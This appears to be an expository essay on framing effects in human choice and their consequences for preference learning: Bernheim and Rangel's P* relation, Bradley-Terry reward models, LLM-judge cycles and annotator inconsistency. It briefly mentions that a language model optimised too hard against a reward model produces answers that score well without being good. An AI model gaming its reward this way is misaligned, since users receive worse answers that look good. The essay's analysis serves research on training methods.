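# Learning preferences that hold across framings, and acting when they leave options unranked

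## Choices that change with presentation, and systems that learn from choices

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by how the options are presented, when the options themselves stay the same. In the standard example, 10 of 100 people who have an operation die, and a doctor can tell the next patient either that the survival rate is 90% or that the mortality rate is 10%. Patients who hear the survival rate choose differently from those who hear the mortality rate, though both describe the same outcome. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, showed that rewording a problem could reverse people's preferences about money and about human lives. The effect now matters to AI developers too, because they train language models partly on judgments about which of two answers is better. If a judgment depends on how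 the answers are presented, it is not obvious what a model should learn from it.

The medical figures go back to *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982), which asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery kills some patients early, but more are alive after five years than with radiation. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reprints one version of the question. In the survival wording, of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation the numbers are 100, 77 and 22. The mortality wording gives the same data as deaths, with 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for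 radiation. Of the 247 people who read the survival wording, 18% favoured radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality wording. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the wording than clinic patients.

Most people preferred surgery under both wordings, but the size of that majority differed by 26 points. A different group read each wording. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this gap means that at least a quarter of such people would pick one treatment after reading about survival and the other after reading about death.

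In another problem the majority does flip. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) told respondents that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these respondents, 72% chose the certain option. Other respondents read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the certain option became "400 people will die", and only 22% chose it. The effect also appeared when the same people answered both versions within a few minutes. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, people were puzzled. Even after rereading the problems, they still wanted to take the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and gamble when they were described as deaths, but they also wanted their answers to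 be consistent.

*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026) reports a replication with fully described options, in which the two wordings still produced different choices, with an odds ratio of 1.84. The effect therefore can't be due only to "200 people will be saved" leaving the other 400 unmentioned.

### Frames

A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that can change what a person chooses but is irrelevant to how good the options are. This definition follows Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008). In the ordinary economic model, a person's choice depends only on the menu *A*, the set of available options. Salant and Rubinstein add the frame *f*, so the same person can choose differently from the same menu under different frames. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel independently developed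 a similar model and call the frame an ancillary condition.

Most of what follows concerns three kinds of frame: wording, order and default. The cancer and disease problems vary the wording. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the cancer result to people giving more weight to cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% than to raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

A candidate's place on a ballot can influence a voter. In one simple mechanism, which Salant and Rubinstein take from Herbert Simon, a person goes down a list and chooses the first option that is good enough. If two options are good enough, the person chooses whichever is listed first.

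A default is the option a person ends up with by doing nothing, such as the item an online shop has already ticked. Salant and Rubinstein model its pull as a bonus added to the default's value, so people switch only to an option that is better by more than the bonus. Kahneman and Tversky found this pattern with imaginary jobs that differed in salary and workplace temperature. Most people did not want to switch, whichever job they started in.

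If a feature of a presentation carries information about how good the options are, a sensible person should respond to it. Such a feature is not a frame, and Salant and Rubinstein leave these cases out of their theory. Someone has to decide which features are frames, and this is not always easy. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) argues that even logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, because speakers do not choose their words at random.

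### How a language model learns from comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text, and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it reliably answers questions.
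2. For each of many prompts they collect two answers, and a judge picks the better one. Each pick is one comparison.
3. They turn a copy of the language model into a reward model, which reads a prompt with an answer and outputs a single number. Training raises the number for answers that judges picked and lowers it for answers they rejected.
4. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

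The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so if developers optimise a language model too hard against it in the last step, the language model will produce answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and says RLHF is used to teach style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

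Step 3 needs a rule that connects numbers to picks, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a reward *r* and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two rewards. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the judge should pick A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference.

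Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed picks as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's pick. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B, so a surprising pick changes the rewards more than an expected one.

Using the model does not require believing that people carry such numbers in their heads. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends it for its simple training objective and denies that it shows human values to be scalar. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a precise account of what the fitted rewards represent. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training recovers the true rates at which judges prefer one answer to another, provided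 those rates have the Bradley-Terry form. Otherwise, it finds the closest rates that do have that form, giving more weight to pairs that come up more often.

The fitted reward can therefore depend on how the answers were presented. Suppose a judge picks A 90% of the time when A comes first on the screen and 40% of the time when it comes second. If the developers show both orders equally often and do not record the order, the overall rate is 65%, and the fitted reward of A exceeds that of B by about 0.62. If their software always puts A first, the gap grows to about 2.2. If it always puts A second, the gap is −0.41, and B gets the higher reward. The answers are the same in all three cases, and after training, no one can tell from the reward alone how much of the gap comes from the software's ordering and how much from the quality of the answers.

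*From Approximation to Emergence* lists human annotators, expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers as possible sources of labels. AI judges are far cheaper than human ones, and Lambert reports that in academic work their comparisons are about as useful for training, though leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. An AI judge's choices can also depend on presentation, since it too reads the answers in some order and under some instruction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating human choices as ground truth, because people make them under particular instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

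Some methods also do without the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model itself to make the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The language model's own probabilities then serve as the rewards. DPO is still in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a Japanese and English model on example answers and then with DPO, without reinforcement learning at that stage. Because DPO relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula, an uneven mix of frames distorts its results in the same way.

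### Rankings with gaps

A single reward function gives every option a number, so it always produces a complete ranking, in which any two options are either exactly equal or one is better. In an incomplete ranking, some pairs are neither ordered nor equal.

Two options are unordered for someone, rather than equal, if slightly improving either one still leaves the person with no preference. McKenzie and colleagues mention a hat that someone values at between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind. Offered the hat or $15, this person may have no preference. If they valued the two exactly equally, raising the offer to $15.50 would make them prefer the money, but it probably won't.

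Once a ranking has gaps, the phrase "the best option" needs care. Another example from McKenzie and colleagues has options with scores on two attributes, and a person who gives one attribute somewhere between two and three times the weight of the other. Let the options be three answers to a question, and the attributes accuracy and clarity, with accuracy counting for more:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Total if accuracy counts double | Total if accuracy counts triple |
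|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 |

A and B both beat C at every weight in the range. B beats A if accuracy counts double but loses to A if it counts triple, and the person's values don't narrow the range any further.

Salant and Rubinstein define a best option as one that is at least as good as every alternative, and an undominated option as one that no available alternative beats. In a complete ranking, the same options meet both definitions. Here, neither A nor B is at least as good as the other, so there is no best answer, but both are undominated. Giving the user either one is defensible, but giving C is a mistake. A finite menu always has at least one undominated option if the ranking has no cycles, because anyone who keeps moving to a better option must eventually stop.

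Tversky and Kahneman treat framing effects as errors, because they hold that a rational person's preference should not depend on how the options are described. McKenzie and colleagues reply that this assumes the person has a complete ranking. If a person's values leave two treatments unordered, and no third treatment beats either of them, then picking surgery under one wording and radiation under the other involves no error. The dispute matters a good deal for whether people are rational, but it matters less for a system that has seen only the two conflicting picks, because on either view those picks give it no grounds for ranking one treatment above the other.

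### Which picks should count

The simplest policy is to use every pick and let the conflicts average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that an annotator who chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They distinguish this from variation that follows surface wording or the order of presentation, which a model should not learn. Averaging treats both alike, and the average depends on how often the developers happened to use each frame, as the example of the two screen orders showed.

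Developers could instead fix one standard presentation. Kahneman and Tversky considered this remedy for human decision makers and found it easier to recommend than to carry out. For example, it is unclear whether a public health policy should be judged by overall deaths, deaths from disease, or deaths from the one disease in question. Showing people both descriptions together does not guarantee a neutral presentation either. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (2013), participants who saw survival figures, whether alone or alongside mortality figures, chose surgery more often than those who saw only mortality figures.

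Kahneman and Tversky advised testing a preference by framing the problem in more than one way. A more cautious policy based on that advice could have a system learn only from picks that stay the same across framings. Bernheim and Rangel built a theory of welfare on a similar idea, ranking one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. Such a ranking will usually have gaps, and ordinary training can't represent these gaps because a single reward function assigns every option a number. When the judge's picks depend on the frame, designers therefore have to decide which picks the system should learn from and how it should act when those picks leave options unranked. For example, the picks that hold under every frame might rule out answer C but leave A and B unranked, and the system still has to give the user one reply.

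## The ranking that never overrules a choice

Economists usually infer a person's ranking from their choices, a method called revealed preference. If someone takes tea when they could have had coffee, economists infer that the person ranks tea above coffee. This method fails if the same person takes coffee when the same menu is reworded. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, still infer rankings from choices, but their unambiguous choice relation, P*, ranks *x* above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Where choices conflict, P* leaves the options unranked.

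Bernheim and Rangel treat choices themselves as the guide to welfare and make no attempt to work out what the person really wants. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, offers several reasons for this. Choices may be the best available evidence of well-being, a society that respects them may tend to make people better off, or people may have a right to decide for themselves. But Salant and Rubinstein regard choice and well-being as independent in principle. Even if they are right, P* still records where a person's choices agree.

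### Choice situations and the two relations

A choice situation is a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the menu of options and *d* is the frame, or ancillary condition. For example, choosing between surgery and radiation after reading survival figures is a different situation from choosing between them after reading mortality figures. *C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. It often contains only one option, but if the person would take either of two, it contains both.

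The welfare-relevant domain is the collection of situations whose choices count as evidence. The working paper behind the article, *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), assumes that every finite menu appears in the domain under at least one frame, and that the person is always willing to choose something, though "neither" can be one of the options. The person need not have faced every menu, as long as their choices from the others can be reliably predicted.

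The two relations are then:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ in the domain with } x, y \in X$$

$$x\,R'\,y \iff y \in C(X,d) \text{ implies } x \in C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ in the domain with } x, y \in X$$

*x* P* *y* means that *x* is better than *y*, in the sense that the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. *x* R' *y* means that *x* is no worse than *y*, in the sense that whenever both are available and the person is willing to take *y*, they are also willing to take *x*. Suppose someone would take either tea or coffee under one frame, and only tea under another. Then tea R' coffee holds, but tea P* coffee does not. If a person must always choose exactly one option, R' and P* agree about any two different options.

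### Why P* has no cycles

A ranking that places *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a* has a cycle. Someone who acted on this ranking would pay a little to swap *c* for *b*, then *b* for *a*, then *a* for *c*. They would end up with the option they started with and less money.

P* can't have a cycle. Suppose it ranked *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*, and the person were offered all three at once. They couldn't choose *b* with *a* available, *c* with *b* available, or *a* with *c* available. But they must choose something, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

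Bernheim and Rangel prove slightly more than this. A chain of R' comparisons can't lead back to its start if any link is also a P* comparison. If *a* P* *b*, the person never chooses *b* from the menu of all the options in the chain. If *b* R' *c*, they would choose *c* only if they would also choose *b*, so they never choose *c* either. Continuing around the chain rules out every option, which again is impossible. A planner can therefore use P* for "better" and R' for "no worse" without creating such a cycle.

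None of this requires the person to be rational, but it does require the large menu. Bernheim and Rangel show why with an example that has three options and only one frame:

| Menu | The person chooses | Undominated under P* |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | a |
| {b, c} | b | b |
| {a, c} | c | a and c |
| {a, b, c} | a | a |

The person never chooses *b* when *a* is available, so *a* P* *b*. They never choose *c* when *b* is available, so *b* P* *c*. A transitive ranking would have to place *a* above *c*. But the person chooses *c* from {a, c} and *a* from {a, b, c}, so P* leaves *a* and *c* unranked. P* is therefore not transitive, but it has no cycles, and every menu still has at least one undominated option.

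The row for the menu {a, c} looks odd because *a* counts as undominated even though the person doesn't choose it. Bernheim and Rangel defend this kind of result with an example. Someone takes strawberry jam whenever the shop offers it with one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when the shop offers thirty flavours. Leaving with nothing may be best for this person, since they chose it from the full display, or strawberry may be best, since they chose it over each alternative when the decision was simpler. Their choices alone don't show which is best, so P* leaves the two unranked.

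Without the last row of the table, the domain contains only the three pairs, and P* places *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, which is a cycle. Each pair still has a best option, but on the menu of all three, P* places another option above each one. Observing a choice from that menu would break the cycle, whatever the person chose. Choosing *a* would remove the ranking of *c* above *a*, choosing *b* that of *a* above *b*, and choosing *c* that of *b* above *c*.

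### Why no finer ranking respects every choice

P* can leave many options unranked, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that any finer ranking must overrule some of the person's choices.

An option on a menu is improvable if the ranking places another option on that menu above it. A ranking never overrules a choice if no option the person chooses from a menu, under any frame in the domain, is improvable on that menu. P* passes this test by definition, and so does an empty ranking, which compares nothing. The theorem is that every ranking that passes contains only comparisons that P* also makes. This holds because if another ranking places *x* above *y* and P* does not, the person chooses *y* under some frame from a menu containing both. The other ranking makes *y* improvable on that menu, so it overrules the choice.

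In a 2016 restatement of the framework, Bernheim asks for a welfare ranking that has no cycles, that places *x* above *y* whenever the person never chooses *y* with *x* available, and that never places another available option above the one the person chose. P* is the only ranking that meets all three requirements. The second requires the ranking to include all of P*, and the third prevents it from adding anything. Since P* has no cycles, the first requirement is redundant.

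An ordinary reward model does overrule choices. For the judge whose picks between A and B depended on their order on the screen, a reward model trained on an equal mix of both orders gives A the higher reward, even though the judge usually picks B when A comes second. P* leaves the two answers unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with ranking options by what people choose under the majority of frames. There is no natural way to count frames, because anyone can invent endless variations of one frame so that it outnumbers another. And people may choose best under a rare frame, for example if they misunderstand their options unless someone explains them in a particular way.

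P*, the finest ranking that respects every choice, may rank nothing. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a shopper has a fixed weight for each product, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and buys the product with the highest result. Enough advertising can lead the shopper to buy any product, so P* is empty if the domain includes every possible advertising campaign. Someone who had recorded the advertisements along with the purchases could estimate the relative weights, but P* ignores this information because it treats all frames in the domain alike.

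### Unanimity across selves

There is often an easier way to compute P*. Imagine that each frame *d* brings out a different "self" with its own utility function *u_d*, and say that *x* is unanimously better than *y* if every self gives *x* the higher utility. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* coincides with this unanimous ranking under two conditions:

- every menu appears in the domain under every frame;
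- within each frame, the person chooses whatever maximises that frame's utility function.

If every self gives *x* more utility than *y*, no self will choose *y* when *x* is available, so *x* P* *y*. Conversely, if *x* P* *y*, the person chooses *x* from the menu {x, y} under every frame, so every self must give *x* more utility. This step requires the menu to appear under every frame. Under these conditions P* is also transitive, because each self's ranking is transitive.

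Bernheim stresses that P* depends only on choices, so two psychological theories that predict the same choices lead to the same P*. Using P* therefore doesn't require believing that people really contain several selves.

Bernheim and Rangel apply the result to anchoring, in which an arbitrary number that someone has just seen affects what they choose. They suppose that a person consumes amounts *y* and *z* of two goods, and makes choices that maximise

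$$U(y, z \mid d) = u(y) + d\,v(z)$$

where the anchor sets the weight *d* somewhere between a lowest value *d_L* and a highest value *d_H*. Both *u* and *v* increase with the amount of the good, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. One bundle of goods is P*-better than another if it has the higher total at both *d_L* and *d_H*. There is no need to check the weights in between, because the difference between the two totals changes in a straight line as *d* rises. If it is positive at both ends, it is positive throughout.

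For example, let *u* and *v* both be the natural logarithm, and let *d* range from 1 to 2. The person has $120 to spend on groceries (*y*) and wine (*z*), which both cost $1 a unit. They spend a share *d*/(1 + *d*) of the money on wine, so they buy 60 units under the lowest anchor and 80 under the highest. If they spend all the money, any amount of wine from 60 to 80 units is undominated, because some anchor would lead them to choose it. Buying 50 units is worse than buying 60 at both extremes, so P* rules it out. If anchors could move *d* only between 1.4 and 1.5, the undominated range would shrink to 70–72 units. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that P* approaches the ordinary complete ranking as inconsistencies in choice become small.

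The earlier example of three answers scored for accuracy and clarity has the same structure if the frame changes the weight on accuracy. In that case, P* rules out C and leaves A and B unranked.

Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who chooses their favourite option in a good mood and their least favourite in a bad mood. Given three options, this person never chooses the middle one. But they would choose it over the bottom option in a good mood and over the top option in a bad mood. P* therefore leaves it unranked against both, which makes it undominated. A system that accepts any undominated option could then select an option the person would not choose from that menu under any frame.

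If the conditions of the theorem fail, P* and unanimity can rank options differently. Bernheim and Rangel's main case is a person who gives extra weight to the present and makes decisions over several days. The frame here is the sequence of decisions, and not every sequence can go with every menu. Bernheim points out that P* may then fail to place one plan above another that gives less on every day. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the person counts today's benefits in full and all later benefits at half. Plan A gives them 10 today, 20 tomorrow and 80 the day after, while Plan B gives them 9, 15 and 70. But if they choose A, they will have a chance tomorrow to swap the rest of the plan for 70 at once and nothing afterwards. They will take the swap, because by then 70 will be worth more to them than 20 plus half of 80. They foresee today that choosing A means getting 10 and then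 70, which is worth 10 + 35 = 45 to them now, while B is worth 9 + 42.5 = 51.5. They therefore choose B although A is available, so P* does not place A above B.

Bernheim replies that anyone uncomfortable with this result is implicitly judging that the choice should not count as evidence, and ought to make that judgment openly. An analyst can act on such a judgment by pruning the welfare-relevant domain before computing P*. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. Their behaviour doesn't show that they want to be in an accident. Bernheim later defined a mistake as a choice that a person makes because they misunderstand their options, despite having the right information, and would make differently if they understood them. Pruning can only add comparisons to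 P* or leave it unchanged, so the decision about what to prune can matter a great deal. But P* takes the domain as given and provides no test for mistakes. Asking the person which of two conflicting choices to trust doesn't solve the problem, since their answer is one more choice under one more frame. If the conflict survives pruning, P* gives no guidance about those options, and the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck criticise it for having nothing to offer people who choose inconsistently.

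### Learning from pairs

The data for preference learning rarely satisfy Bernheim and Rangel's assumption about menus. Reward models usually learn from choices between two answers, and *ELSPR* (2025) reports that evaluations with a language model as judge also mainly compare pairs. When the domain contains only pairs, P* becomes a relation that Salant and Rubinstein study, which places *x* above *y* if the person chooses *x* from {x, y} under every frame. This relation includes every comparison P* would make if the domain also had larger menus. It can include more, because there are no choices from larger menus to contradict it. It can also have cycles, because no menu contains all the options in a cycle.

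Ordinary training hides these cycles. If *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a* at the same rate, and each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same reward. A developer looking only at the rewards couldn't tell this cycle from three equally good answers.

AI judges produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them in all four of its test scenarios with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They were generally more common when the models being compared were closer in quality, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more of them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Having a judge reason step by step before comparing two answers made it more accurate but also more prone to cycles. *ELSPR* reports that earlier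 researchers tried six prompt templates to reduce cycles, with limited success. These judges are old, and newer ones may well produce fewer cycles, but a developer can't assume they produce none.

Developers can recover the guarantee by finding one frame under which a judge compares every pair of answers and its picks contain no cycle. Any comparison that agrees across all frames must also hold under that one, so the agreed comparisons can't form a cycle either. Bernheim and Rangel don't discuss training data, but this argument follows from the definitions. If the judge compares every pair under every frame, and the picks within each frame are transitive, then the agreed comparisons are transitive too.

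It is essential that the judge compares all the pairs under the same frame. Suppose there are three frames, and the judge is perfectly consistent within each of them:

| Frame | Judge's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b |

To save money, the developers test each pair under only two frames. They compare *a* with *b* under frames 1 and 3, *b* with *c* under frames 1 and 2, and *c* with *a* under frames 2 and 3. The two picks agree for each pair, but together the results place *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. Testing each pair under its third frame would have reversed the pick, leaving the three answers unranked. A dataset can therefore pass every agreement check and still contain a cycle, even though the judge has no cycle under any frame.

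Developers could instead use larger menus, without showing the judge every possible one. When they find a cycle among agreed comparisons, they can put all the answers in that cycle on one menu and ask the judge to pick the best. Whichever answer the judge picks, one of the comparisons in the cycle no longer holds.

Choices from larger menus may be less trustworthy, however. Bernheim notes that if the order of a list sways people when it has three or more options but not when it has two, an analyst has grounds for keeping only the choices between pairs. The same applies if people compare two options carefully but settle for the first acceptable one on a longer list. If their underlying preferences are well behaved, their choices between pairs will give the right ranking, without cycles. But the developers then can't use larger menus to rule out cycles, so they have to check that the choices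 within a frame are transitive.

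## What counts as a frame, and how far judgments shift with it

P* takes the list of frames as given, so the options it can rank depend on which frames someone chose to include. Swapping the order of two answers on a judge's screen clearly changes only the frame. If the user's situation changes, and a question about a headache now comes from someone who has just hit their head, then clearly more than the frame has changed, because a different answer may now be better. For less clear cases, developers need a rule they can apply without already knowing which answer is better.

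An analyst could remove any inconsistency by adding the circumstances to the description of the options. "Surgery, described by its survival rate" and "surgery, described by its mortality rate" would then be two different options, and a patient who accepted one and refused the other would not be contradicting themselves. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every circumstance goes into the description, each option appears in only one decision, and a person's choices give little guidance about any other decision.

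Bernheim and Rangel's own rule is to imagine handing the choice to somebody else. A condition is a frame if it concerns the act of choosing and so changes with the chooser, as an anchor does. Conditions that concern only what it is like to have the option stay the same whoever chooses, so they are not frames. For example, a planner who must give someone either a red car or a green one can sensibly ask which the person would pick, because the colour of a car doesn't depend on who picks it. Bernheim and Rangel don't count hunger as a frame either, because it affects what a person gets out of a meal.

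Bernheim and Rangel were thinking of economic policy, but their rule fits preference learning closely because the purpose of training is to hand the choice to a system. The judge compares two answers, while the eventual user receives only the one the system picked. By then the order of the answers on the judge's screen no longer exists, but the user's question, knowledge and needs remain.

### Hard cases

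Suppose a labelling company gives its judges 20 seconds for each pair of answers. This deadline doesn't affect the user, so it is a frame. A user whose kitchen is on fire is also short of time, but that is true whoever judges the answers, so it is not a frame. A judge should prefer a short answer when the user is in a hurry, but not merely because the judge is. Treating the judge's deadline as a frame does not make a hurried pick as trustworthy as a careful one. If a hurried pick conflicts with a careful one, the developers can keep both and leave the answers unranked, or prune the hurried pick because the judge had no time to read.

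A stated purpose can belong to the user or to the judge. In one request that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, a user asks which household items people misuse for self-injury and says they want to avoid the risks. The researchers expected this purpose to make the request less harmful, yet 11% of annotators scored it over 15 points more harmful than a version without the purpose. The researchers count these ratings as inconsistent, but an annotator could defend them if they suspect that people with bad intentions also give good reasons.

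The judge's purpose is harder to classify. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people change their judgments when they believe they are training a system, and sometimes override their own view to teach it a norm. That belief does not affect what the user receives, so it is a frame under the delegation rule. But a judge who thinks about training may be deciding how a system should treat everyone, while another judge is deciding only which answer they like. If so, the two are answering different questions, and different picks would not conflict.

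Asking "which is worse?" instead of "which is better?" can also change the result. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a dream holiday, which is beautiful but expensive and far away, and a local break with no striking advantages or drawbacks. People tend to pick the dream holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. With two options, the one that is better overall can't also be worse overall, so the difference between the questions is a frame. The questions differ in more than framing if developers use "better" to ask about quality and "worse" to ask about danger. One answer can be both more useful and more dangerous, so a judge can pick it both times without being inconsistent.

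The word "helpful" causes a different problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that it may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Delegation doesn't help, because whoever picks the answer still has to give the word a meaning. It makes more sense to treat the two readings as separate questions than as frames. If developers demanded agreement across them, they would keep only the comparisons in which one answer is both more informative and more supportive. They would do better to ask about each quality separately, or to tell the judge what this user needs.

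Consistency checks won't reveal the problem either, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can give the same pick under every order and wording. To find such differences in interpretation, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or testing whether groups respond differently to the same items. They treat "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as the same question, but say that adding "and complete" to "Is this response accurate?" brings in a new criterion. Even the first two questions may differ, since "assist the user effectively" may push a judge away from comfort and towards practical advice.

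### The list is a value judgment

Anyone who calls a feature of a choice a frame is claiming that it makes no difference to what is good for people. Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid claims about what is good for people, but Naik and Reck (2024) argue in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Bernheim and Rangel still rely informally on the idea that frames don't affect welfare. Dalton and Ghosal (2010) reject that idea in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, arguing that frames do affect welfare even though a person can't control them at the moment of choice.

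Bernheim and Rangel's timing example shows how such disagreements arise. Someone prefers *x* to *y* at the moment of consumption, but preferred *y* to *x* the day before. One analyst trusts the earlier choice because the person was free of temptation. Another trusts the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. The choices alone can't show which analyst is right, so Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choice as a frame and leave *x* and *y* unranked.

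A list of frames that is too long can remove useful comparisons. Suppose a judge prefers a comforting answer for users who have just lost a parent and an informative one for everyone else. If the developers treat bereavement as part of the user's situation, they can keep both comparisons. If they list it as a frame, the two preferences conflict, and the system learns nothing about which answer to give either group. Adding a frame is the reverse of pruning, so for a fixed set of options it can never add a comparison to P*. If the list is too short, the system may learn from accidents of presentation.

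Bernheim and Rangel reply that their method works whichever features an analyst counts as part of the frame, and that if two analysts reach different conclusions because they counted different features, the method shows where they disagree. This is an advantage over ordinary training. Developers who record only which answer won have also decided which features to ignore, but outsiders can't see what they decided. If developers published a list of the ignored features and recorded the frame of each pick, a critic could remove one feature from the list and recompute the ranking. That would show how much the feature affects the ranking, but not whether it belongs on the list.

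### How often people change their ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies by how much they like them. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score requests to a chatbot by how harmful they are, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

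| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required (1 is the maximum) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These numbers don't measure framing effects. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two replies were not identical, so the person may have had a good reason to score them differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include, and it is 55% in a wider pool with the same similarity threshold. For PluriHarms, the researchers had to use a lower threshold because no annotator rated the same prompt twice, and this let in requests that really differ. In 106 cases with a gap of more than 15 points, the annotator gave the higher score to the request that the researchers also considered more harmful.

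The cleanest PRISM evidence comes from 44 cases in which someone rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand into four kinds:

| Kind | What lies behind the rating | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but answers anyway | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
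| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret with care |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the reply or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
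| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question months apart were only weakly related. The researchers classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This is unsurprising, because they used that category when they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score over another. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the figure of 25 out of 44 doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

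For evidence about wording, Ghafouri and colleagues turned to three pairs of PluriHarms requests that they considered equally harmful. Of the 281 pairs of ratings, 70.8% differed by at most 15 points, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% by more than 30. The results for each pair of requests are more informative than the total:

| Subject of the requests | Pairs of ratings | Mean score, version A | Mean score, version B | More than 30 points apart |
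|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The two reactor requests use different technical terms, and one annotator scored them 100 and 0. The average also fell by 15 points, so the wording seems to have shifted scores in one direction. For the app, 20 people changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages are almost equal because the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. Anyone comparing only the averages would have missed these changes.

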